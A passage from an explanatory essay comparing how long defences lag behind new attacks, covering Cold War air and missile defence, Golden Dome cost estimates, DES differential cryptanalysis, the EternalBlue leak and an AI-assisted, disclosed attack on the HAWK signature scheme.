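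The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, ten months before the first SAGE sector opened, and SAGE could not stop such missiles. Its centres were also easy targets. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, had complained that even his headquarters was at the mercy of "a man with a bazooka passing in a car". In 1959 and 1960 the US government cancelled a new long-range fighter and a set of hardened SAGE centres, and cut the planned number of anti-aircraft missile squadrons from 29 to 8. *The Emerging Shield* (Schaffel 1991), the air force's official history, describes a dramatic decline in bomber defences over the next two decades. The next case covers the effort to stop missiles.

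### The sum

The lead was 4 years and 1 month. The defence time depends on what counts as a defence.

| Defence in place | Date | Defence time | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent radar network in the United States | end of 1952 | 7 years 5 months | 3 years 4 months |
| First SAGE sector | June 1958 | 12 years 11 months | 8 years 10 months |
| Complete SAGE system | 1963 | about 18 years | about 14 years |
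| Reliable protection of cities from missiles | not achieved | no end | no end |

These figures somewhat overstate the early danger, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs for the first year or two after its first test. The figures also include years in which the Americans were hardly trying to build defences. The permanent radar network took about 3 years and 9 months from approval to operation. If Congress had approved it on the day of the first American test, and the work had gone at the same speed, it would have been ready in April 1949, four months before the first Soviet test. SAGE took 8 years and 5 months from the first meeting of Valley's committee to the first working sector. If that work had started in July 1945, the first sector would have been ready in December 1953, more than four years after the Soviet test.

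### Why there was no defence in 1949

Those who think defence was impossible can cite the best air defence of the Second World War. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie recalled the day in August 1944 when the British shot down 97 of 101 German flying bombs aimed at London. He observed that the survivors would not have thought the record good if the other four had been atomic. His argument grew stronger as the attacker went from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs and then to missiles in about eight years, less time than it took to open one SAGE air defence sector.

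But Brodie's argument is about large attacks, and the first Soviet arsenal was tiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that five bombers each attack a different city and the defence has a 50 per cent chance of stopping each one. It has a 3 per cent chance of stopping them all, but on average it saves two or three cities. A partial defence would have been most useful in the first few years after 1949, when the United States had almost none.

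That is the best reason for blaming neglect. Schaffel traces the neglect to the air force's conviction that "the best defense is a good offense", which made money for radar look like money taken from bombers. Public complacency and the CIA's forecasts also contributed. But an earlier start would not have produced SAGE in time. Its computers became reliable only in 1953, when engineers replaced Whirlwind's memory tubes with small magnetic rings and the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks. A network built in the 1940s would have relied on people plotting aircraft by hand, and low-flying bombers could have flown between its radars undetected.

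Defenders of American policy answer that the threat of retaliation protected the country. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs, and any Soviet leader who destroyed a few American cities could expect to lose far more of his own. The country would have needed the same bombers in a war anyway, so this protection cost little extra. No nuclear attack came during the exposed period or in the decades since.

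The absence of a Soviet attack is limited evidence that the American monopoly deterred one. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway says that Stalin did not want a war in the late 1940s and expected the next one in twenty or thirty years. If so, the Soviet Union needed little deterring. The monopoly also did not make Stalin noticeably more cautious in lesser disputes, since he blockaded West Berlin while only the United States had the bomb.

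Deterrence nevertheless best explains why the United States could safely build its defences so late. Neglect explains the lack of radar in 1949, but a government that had started in 1945 would still have had a defence that let some attackers through, and would still have depended on its bombers. Much of the defence the United States eventually built served those bombers. According to Schaffel's book, the air force accepted the Arctic radars because early warning would help its bombers survive to strike back. Deterrence requires an enemy who can be identified and has something to lose, so it would do little against an accident or a group willing to die.

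## Missile defence from the 1950s to 2026

The US Army began developing an interceptor for long-range missiles in 1957, the year the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the United States has since spent more than $400 billion on missile defence, in 2020 dollars. It also finds that no American system has proved effective against realistic ICBM attacks, and it expects little improvement for another 15 years. On that view, the defence time is 69 years so far. A late defence might still become effective against a weak attacker, even if it never does against Russia.

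### Why a warhead is hard to hit

An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

During the boost phase the missile is a large, bright target, but an interceptor on land or at sea has to start within about 500 kilometres of the meeting point and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. The defence has more time while the warhead is in space, but the warhead is only about a metre long and travels at more than 7 kilometres a second. Foil balloons released as decoys follow exactly the same path because there is no air to slow them, and the attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. Air strips the light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so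 of flight, so a defence that waits until then can protect only a small area, such as one city.

Putting several warheads on a missile makes these problems worse. The Soviet SS-18 could carry ten, so a defender who missed it during the boost phase would have had to find ten warheads among the decoys. An attacker can also blind the early-warning radars by setting off a warhead on the way. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create an electrically charged cloud more than 400 kilometres wide, and the radars could not track anything behind it.

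### How many get through

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, failures are independent, and the defender fires two at each warhead. A warhead gets through only if both miss, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Against 100 warheads, 4 get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 per cent.

| Interceptors per warhead | Share getting through | Average hits from 100 warheads | Chance of no hits |
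|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | almost none |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.16 | 85% |

Firing four interceptors at each of the 100 warheads would take 400 interceptors, plus four more for every decoy that the defender cannot rule out. This would be enough only if interceptors failed independently, which is an optimistic assumption. Interceptors of the same design share the same flaws, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next.

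Suppose each interceptor still works 80 per cent of the time, but half of the failures come from a trick that defeats all of them at once. In one attack out of ten, every warhead gets through. In the other nine, two interceptors per warhead let through about 1.2 warheads on average. The overall average rises from 4 hits to 11, and extra interceptors cannot bring it below 10. The chance of no hits improves to 26 per cent, because half of the failures now happen together, but the country has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 cities.

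### From Nike-Zeus to Safeguard

The interceptors of the Army's first system, Nike-Zeus, carried nuclear warheads, so they did not need to hit their targets directly. In tests in 1962, some passed close enough to dummy warheads to have destroyed them. But each tracking radar could follow only one target at a time, and the system could not distinguish warheads from decoys. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, chose to develop a better design, Nike-X, instead of deploying Nike-Zeus. Nike-X's radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects at once. Its short-range missile, Sprint, was fast enough to be launched after the atmosphere had filtered out the light decoys.

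Nike-X dealt with the worst faults of Nike-Zeus, but by then engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile. In September 1967 McNamara argued that a heavy defence of the whole country might cost $40 billion and that the Soviet Union would respond by adding enough weapons to cancel it out. In the same speech he announced Sentinel, a thin defence against China that would cost about $5 billion.

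Safeguard, Nixon's replacement for Sentinel, was completed at only one site, in North Dakota, where 100 interceptors guarded missile silos. It cost about $6 billion. The site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. The Army shut most of it down a few months later. The United States had taken 18 years to get from the start of Nike-Zeus to a working defence. By then the Soviet Union was deploying missiles with several warheads each, so a small part of its force could have used up all the interceptors.

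### Shields and build-ups

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop competing in missile defences when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and they cut this to one site in 1974. The treaty's supporters feared that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles, and both would spend more without becoming safer.

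An invented example shows how this could happen even if the shield works badly. A planner wants 50 warheads to reach their targets and thinks the enemy's future defence might stop anything from 20 to 80 per cent of them. To be safe, he builds 250. If the defence stops only 20 per cent, 200 warheads get through instead of 50, and the defended country is worse off than if it had built nothing. The American Physical Society study points out that planners have good reason to be this cautious. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and must then last another decade, so planners must guess at defences 20 years ahead.

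Britain responded to the Soviet defences around Moscow, which had only 64 interceptors, by spending about £1 billion on a programme called Chevaline. It replaced one of the three warheads on each British submarine missile with decoys and other aids for getting past the defences. The United States began putting several warheads on its missiles in 1970, partly because it feared a nationwide Soviet defence, which the Soviet Union never built.

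Fear of missile defences only partly explains the build-up, because both arsenals kept growing for more than a decade after the treaty, when neither side had much of a defence to overcome. Since the United States left the treaty in 2002, Vladimir Putin has announced a larger missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and several other weapons meant to get past American defences, so the link between those defences and Russia's programme is fairly direct. The link is less clear for China, which has dug hundreds of new silos but might have wanted them anyway to help its missiles survive an American first strike.

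### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Nitze's tests

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent about $30 billion in ten years and deployed nothing. Its most useful product may have been two criteria for judging missile defences, which Reagan's arms-control adviser Paul Nitze set out in February 1985.

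Nitze's first requirement was that a defence be survivable, since otherwise the enemy would destroy it at the start of a war. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defence must cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below one).

The programme's most serious candidate was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would ram missiles during the boost phase. Two of its advocates, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, argued in 1990 that it passed the cost test. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reuse their method and show how much depends on the time a missile's engines burn. Leaving out minor corrections, the number of satellites needed is

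N = n × 4R² sin L / (v(t − d))²

Here n is the number of missiles launched together from one place, R the Earth's radius, L the highest latitude the satellites must cover, v the interceptor's speed, t the burn time and d the delay before the interceptor leaves. The fraction is the ratio of the area the satellites patrol to the area one of them can reach in time. At any moment most of the satellites are too far from the launch site to intercept the missiles, so the defender needs many of them.

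Against four North Korean missiles, with interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second and a delay of 30 seconds, the formula gives about 410 satellites if the missiles burn for 289 seconds and about 5,650 if they burn for 100 seconds.

Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds for the SS-18, including the time it took to release its warheads. Stein and colleagues used data from a Russian space rocket built from the same missile to calculate that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. By the formula, hitting the missile before burnout would take six or seven times as many satellites as Canavan and Teller's figure implies. Brilliant Pebbles was also vulnerable to attack. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where the idea began, estimated that small ground-launched missiles that could shoot down the satellites had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. The government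 cancelled the programme in 1993.

### Forty-four interceptors

After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States wanted a defence against North Korea, Iran and Iraq by 2004. It met the deadline by exempting the programme from the usual rule that the Pentagon must test weapons before buying them. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each costs about $70 million and has to hit a warhead directly in space. The American Physical Society study estimates that the whole system will cost around $90 billion.

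The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. With so few tests, the true success rate under test conditions could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The test conditions were also easy. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, the sun lit the target against a dark sky in every successful test, and any decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The system has never faced several attacking missiles at once.

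The system's defenders can still make a reasonable case. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead and failures are independent, firing four at one warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. The Pentagon's own testing office concluded that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the physicists' findings in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

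Commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify, so 44 interceptors are enough for 8 to 11 objects. Ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and one convincing decoy, would present 20 objects.

The United States had interceptors in silos 13 years before North Korea first tested an ICBM, in July 2017. But it spent much of that time repairing what it had deployed in a hurry, and made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the part of the interceptor that hits the warhead. Less than six years after its first ICBM test, North Korea flew an ICBM with solid fuel, which burns faster than liquid fuel and leaves less time for an interception.

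### Interceptors in orbit

Solid fuel nearly rules out stopping North Korean missiles from nearby ships or drones. The American Physical Society study found no safe position from which even a fast interceptor, fired without any delay for a decision, could stop a solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 flying from northern North Korea to Boston. Satellites can pass directly overhead, but the study estimates that more would be needed than the simple formula suggests. Its estimates allow for acceleration and longer delays, and require an interceptor to be in range at all times.

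| North Korean attack | Satellites if they fire at once | Satellites with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. The physicists also expect such a system to take a decade or more to build, longer than North Korea took to change fuels.

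They estimate the initial cost of the 5,500 satellites at $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile in the salvo. One more missile would cost the attacker about $20 million. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore between 500 and 900, which they round to 1,000.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, raised the official cost estimate from $175 billion to $185 billion in March 2026 (Edwards 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein*). Two months later the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

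The two figures describe different things, because the CBO priced the president's order when the Pentagon had not released its design. David Mosher, who leads the CBO's national security work, said "I know nothing about what they're actually building", according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). Guetlein says the CBO simply multiplied existing equipment to cover the whole country. He may well be able to build a system for $185 billion, but it will probably do much less than the president ordered. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would use existing weapons against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, and that more advanced technology would follow by 2035.

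Orbiting interceptors make up 60 per cent of the CBO's total. The 7,800 satellites could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, so there would be 780 satellites for each missile. At the price of $22 million per satellite given in SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, that is $17 billion per missile, close to the physicists' estimate. Air drag would bring the satellites down after about five years, so the government would have to replace nearly 1,600 of them every year.

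Guetlein himself seems to accept much of the cost-exchange argument. He told Congress in April 2026 that using multimillion-dollar interceptors to stop growing numbers of cheaper weapons was "an economically untenable proposition in the long term", and that he would not produce the orbiting interceptors if they proved unaffordable (The Cipher Brief, *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome*). Flight tests begin in 2027, but funding is less certain because Senate appropriators slashed a $17 billion request in November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

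### Missile barrages since 2024

Defences against shorter-range missiles with ordinary explosives have a much better record. On 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far from them to count. The American Physical Society study infers that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the missiles that had not failed. Israel's defence ministry claimed a rate of 86 per cent for the twelve-day war of June 2025.

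These defences were useful because a conventional warhead that gets through may do little damage to an air base. They are much weaker evidence about defence against ICBMs, whose warheads fly more than twice as fast. Ten nuclear hits would also have been far too many, and Brodie made the same argument about the flying bombs.

The American war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 exposed another weakness, which is that a war can use up interceptors faster than factories replace them. By the end of July, American stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, the main defences against shorter-range ballistic missiles, had fallen from almost 2,800 to about 1,100, according to a Washington think tank's figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Factories made about 716 a year before the war, so the drop over five months equalled more than two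 years of production.

Patriot interceptors take about three and a half years to arrive after they are ordered, and THAAD interceptors almost four and a half, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. The Pentagon has since signed contracts meant to raise yearly output to 2,000 of the newest Patriot interceptors by 2030 and eventually to 400 THAAD interceptors, but restocking is still expected to take at least three years, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. A country can therefore become exposed again after its defences have worked, simply because it has used its interceptors. Army Times' *Trump’s Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports a CBO warning that restocking may also delay Golden Dome.

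### The case for a partial shield

Supporters of missile defence argue that stopping one or two missiles, whether from North Korea or from an accidental launch, could save millions of lives. Most do not promise to stop a full Russian attack. There is some evidence that the interceptors could stop one or two missiles carrying only simple decoys, but not enough to be confident against ten missiles or a competent effort to fool the interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* argues for better defences partly because even a moderate attack would overwhelm the present 44 interceptors.

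They also argue that an imperfect defence makes an attack harder to plan. Suppose an attacker wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying a particular command post with weapons that never miss. He needs one warhead if there is no defence and four if the defence stops half of all warheads, and even then he cannot know which targets will survive. This is a good argument for protecting missile silos and command posts, but a weaker one for protecting cities, because an attacker who only wants to threaten terrible damage does not care which cities he hits. The argument also assumes that the attacker does not just build more warheads.

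The newest argument is that commercial companies have cut the price of reaching orbit about twentyfold, but launch made up only some 40 per cent of the cost in the physicists' estimate. Free launches would therefore lower a cost ratio from 1,000 to about 600. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports a similar view. Better sensors could shorten the delay before firing, but Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second delay would leave practically no time for a human decision and might lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch.

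On a more hopeful assumption, the military could build and launch interceptors as cheaply as SpaceX does its Starlink satellites, for about $3 million a tonne in total. The 5,500 interceptors would weigh about 3,300 tonnes and cost $10 billion, or $1 billion per attacking missile, which brings the ratio down to 50. That still fails Nitze's test, but a rich country can afford a bad ratio against a poor one. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could probably keep up with a slow North Korean build-up of liquid-fuelled missiles. It could not keep up with a Chinese build-up, and defending against North Korea would be several times more expensive if the missiles used solid fuel.

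## Secret methods of attack on ciphers and software

Missile defence is very expensive even though missiles are widely understood. A secret way of breaking a cipher or getting into a computer can be much cheaper to defend against, because whoever knows the weakness often knows how to fix it. But fixing it may also make the secret useless as a weapon. IBM, the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the AI company Anthropic have each held such a secret, and they used the time it gave them very differently.

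### The cipher that IBM strengthened in secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that its cash machines sent to a central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders did not publish until 1990. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained how he and the other designers had used this knowledge.

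DES uses a secret key of 56 bits (ones and zeros) to turn a block of 64 bits into another 64 bits, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with some of the key, looks up the result in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, shuffles the outputs and combines them with the other half. An attacker cannot follow a message far through the rounds, because unknown key bits affect every lookup.

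Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages at once. The attacker chooses a pair that differ in known places, gets the victim's machine to encrypt both, and keeps track only of the difference between them. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so it leaves the difference unchanged. If ⊕ means comparing two strings and writing 1 wherever they differ, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

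and the key, k, has dropped out.

The S-boxes do change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In one of Coppersmith's examples, a particular input difference can lead to only 8 of the 16 possible output differences, and a quarter of the input pairs with that difference produce the same one of those 8. The attacker links likely changes like this into a path through all the rounds. If the two encrypted messages differ as the path predicts, they probably followed it, and the attacker can work out some of the key.

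IBM defended the cipher by making every such path very unlikely. The designers chose tables in which no output difference comes from more than a quarter of the input pairs, and in which changing one input bit always changes at least two output bits. They also arranged the shuffle so that these changes spread to different tables in the next round. The most likely path that remained repeats every two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli researchers, later found that an attacker needs the path to hold for only twelve of the sixteen rounds, or six repetitions in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 160 trillion. They therefore estimated that the attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's machine, which made it impractical.

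After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules for DES secret. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the American lead in cryptography. The cipher itself was public, but its tables were unexplained, and many people suspected that they hid a trap door. Biham and Shamir began working on the attack in 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), they broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and showed how to break any version with up to fifteen rounds, one fewer than the real cipher, faster than by trying every key.

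IBM and the NSA were therefore about 14 years ahead of these researchers, though a foreign agency could have found the method earlier and kept it secret. IBM and the NSA finished the defence before anyone used the cipher, so its users were never exposed to this attack. Building the defence in advance worked unusually well here because the engineers could test it on paper and change the tables freely until manufacturers put them into chips.

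Secrecy limited who benefited from what IBM knew. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1990 Sean Murphy broke its four-round version with only 20 chosen messages. Biham and Shamir's book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* says that the ciphers designed after DES rested on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. Their designers could have done better with IBM's knowledge. The NSA may have seen this as an advantage, since part of its job was to read other countries' messages.

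The defence was also not general. By the time Coppersmith's paper appeared, Mitsuru Matsui had found a related attack that needed less text and did not require the attacker to choose it. One of IBM's design rules happened to hinder this attack, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used a stronger version that would have helped more.

DES could always be attacked much more simply, by trying all 72 quadrillion keys. According to a passage quoted by SolarSPELL, a digital library, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the cipher against everything except this, and tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48, but the two compromised on 56. A short key favours whoever has the most computing power, which in the 1970s probably meant the NSA, but computers soon became cheaper. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours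 with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the same rate, a 48-bit key would have lasted 13 minutes and a 64-bit key about 20 months. Users could protect themselves by encrypting each message three times with two keys, as some were already doing when Coppersmith wrote.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in SMBv1, an old Windows file-sharing protocol. It let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine by sending it specially made messages. The NSA used the tool for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story republished by the Daily Herald. One former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" and said that if a target had discovered the tool and turned it against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable. Officials discussed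 whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| Summer 2016 | The NSA discovers a huge theft of its hacking tools |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a first set of tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
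| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry attack |
| June 2017 | NotPetya attack |

The date of the theft is uncertain. Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA, 2022) puts it in 2017, but the Post's account implies it happened by the summer of 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the tools released in August 2016 attacked equipment from companies such as Cisco. EternalBlue came out eight months later.

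The NSA had a longer lead than the United States had with the atomic bomb, but for most of that time nobody worked on a patch. IBM could strengthen DES without revealing the attack, because outsiders saw the new tables but not the reason for them. Microsoft could not have fixed Windows in secret, because the patch would have gone to all its customers, including the NSA's targets. The NSA therefore had to give up the weapon before work on the defence could start. After the first leak, officials decided that the tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the companies affected. Microsoft released a patch within about seven months of that leak, so it could probably have produced one years earlier.

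During the years of secrecy, the American military and many other institutions replaced some especially vulnerable software. This may partly explain why WannaCry mostly spared American systems.

### Why the patch came too late for so many

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding money to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, which run the hospitals, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" that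 evening.

The patch had been available for 59 days when the attack began. Most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have been patched. The service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April, but it could not order hospitals to act on them, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The technology body had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that customers must update their systems, but acknowledged that this can be very difficult.

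The warnings were also too mild. US-CERT's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), the American government's notice of 16 March, encourages people to apply the update in a few routine sentences, but does not mention that thieves had a finished tool for exploiting the flaw. Goodin faults NSA officials in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* for failing to make the severity clear. A stronger warning might have drawn other criminals to the flaw, but the most dangerous people already knew about it. The NSA's silence about the danger looks like the least defensible part of its conduct, since it had already given up its exploit.

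NotPetya came a month after WannaCry and did more damage. The White House blamed the Russian military, which it said was trying to destabilise Ukraine. The malware spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), and cost the Danish shipping company Maersk roughly $300 million. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) gives WIRED's estimate of $10 billion for the total damage.

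Even installing the patch did not reliably protect people from NotPetya. The malware combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that takes passwords from a computer's memory, so it could use passwords from one unpatched machine to get into patched ones. The trade publication Smarter MSP also describes this danger. An office with 100 computers, each 99 per cent likely to be patched, probably has at least one that is unpatched.

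### Whether to keep a flaw secret

Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Spies need ways into their targets' computers, and disclosing the flaws one agency has found does not fix the others that its rivals hold. Keith Alexander, a former director, said that the government reports about 90 per cent of the flaws it finds. It is unclear whether anyone else found the EternalBlue flaw during those five years. If nobody did, secrecy did little harm until the theft, and guarding the exploit more securely would have prevented the disaster just as well as disclosing the flaw.

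Smith argued that governments should have to report flaws instead of stockpiling them, because they keep getting stolen and leaked. The Conversation adds that users would have had much more time to update if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier. Two months was too short for the British hospitals to update, but over five years even badly run organisations replace many of their computers. Earlier disclosure would therefore probably have prevented much, but not all, of the damage.

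Suppose, for illustration, that a secret flaw has a 10 per cent chance of getting out each year and would then do $10 billion of damage. Keeping it secret costs an average of $1 billion a year, so it is worth keeping only if the intelligence it provides is worth more than that. The chance that it gets out within five years is 41 per cent. An agency that counted only the harm to its own country would use a lower figure for the damage, because foreign companies like Maersk would bear much of it.

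The American government says it decides case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Since the spring of 2014, the NSA, FBI, CIA and other agencies have reviewed flaws together in a process run by the National Security Council. In November 2017, after both attacks, the government published a charter for the process that favours disclosure unless there is an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Wide use makes a flaw more valuable to spies and more dangerous to everyone else, as Samir Jain, a former White House official, pointed out, so the most important cases are the hardest to decide.

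The process has had little visible success with EternalBlue. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticises the NSA because it seems to have used the process only when it could no longer keep the flaw secret. Now that AI can find flaws in bulk, officials will more often have to decide whether to disclose them.

### HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was one of nine schemes left in an American competition for new signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's designers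 withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

HAWK disguises a very regular grid of points in more than a thousand dimensions, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a suitable extra symmetry of the grid could reduce this to a problem at most half the size, which would halve the number of bits of security. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. Nobody knew such a symmetry for HAWK until Mythos Preview found one.

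The attack on the proposed versions is still impractical. For the smaller one, the estimated work falls from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, according to PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), or to about 2⁸¹ under the assumptions HAWK's designers made. Anthropic did recover working keys for a deliberately weak version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on one large server.

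Withdrawal was an adequate defence because nobody had deployed HAWK. Doubling the key size would have restored its strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers said the obvious fixes would make it uncompetitive. Other quantum-resistant signatures were already standard, so HAWK's potential users lost very little by giving it up. Anthropic, unlike the NSA, also had no use for the attack as a weapon and could gain prestige by publishing it.

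The one-day response looks faster than it was, because Anthropic had shared the attack with the designers in June, giving them at least four weeks to check it. Checking an attack can take up much of the time needed to defend against it. Earlier that summer, another group had published a different attack that seemed to break HAWK completely if certain assumptions held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days testing it with AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of the problem and in none of 51 trials on one twice the size, and he traced the failure to one of the assumptions. The designers would have been wrong to withdraw HAWK because of that paper.

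Anthropic's attack was easier to check because anyone could run it on the weak version. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a shortened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, but it needs far too much data to run in practice. The model found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, argues that verification is now the bottleneck. If AI produces plausible attacks faster than experts can test them, false alarms may delay defenders in identifying a real one.

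Anthropic probably could not have kept the HAWK attack to itself for long. Van Gent thought afterwards that only one modest step had been missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). A human reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. PostQuantum also reports a weaker attack, dated 17 July, which another company's model, GPT-5.6, found by a different route. Anthropic's lead was therefore probably weeks or months, compared with some 14 years for differential cryptanalysis. Leads this short strengthen the case for disclosure, because a secret that others will soon find is of little use to a spy. But many researchers were studying HAWK, and a flaw in an obscure cipher might stay secret much longer.

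A similar weakness in a cipher already in use would take far longer to repair. The consultant who writes PostQuantum says that most organisations he works with would need years to change a cipher's settings everywhere, and that some of their equipment could never be changed. Green thinks the timing is fortunate, because the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography and can still drop a bad choice. This helps less with ciphers built into small devices, such as LEA, an international standard. Mythos Preview has broken a version of LEA with 13 of its 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken. If a later model breaks it, whoever finds the attack will have to decide whether to publish it while devices that cannot be updated are still in use.

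## DNA screening and mirror bacteria

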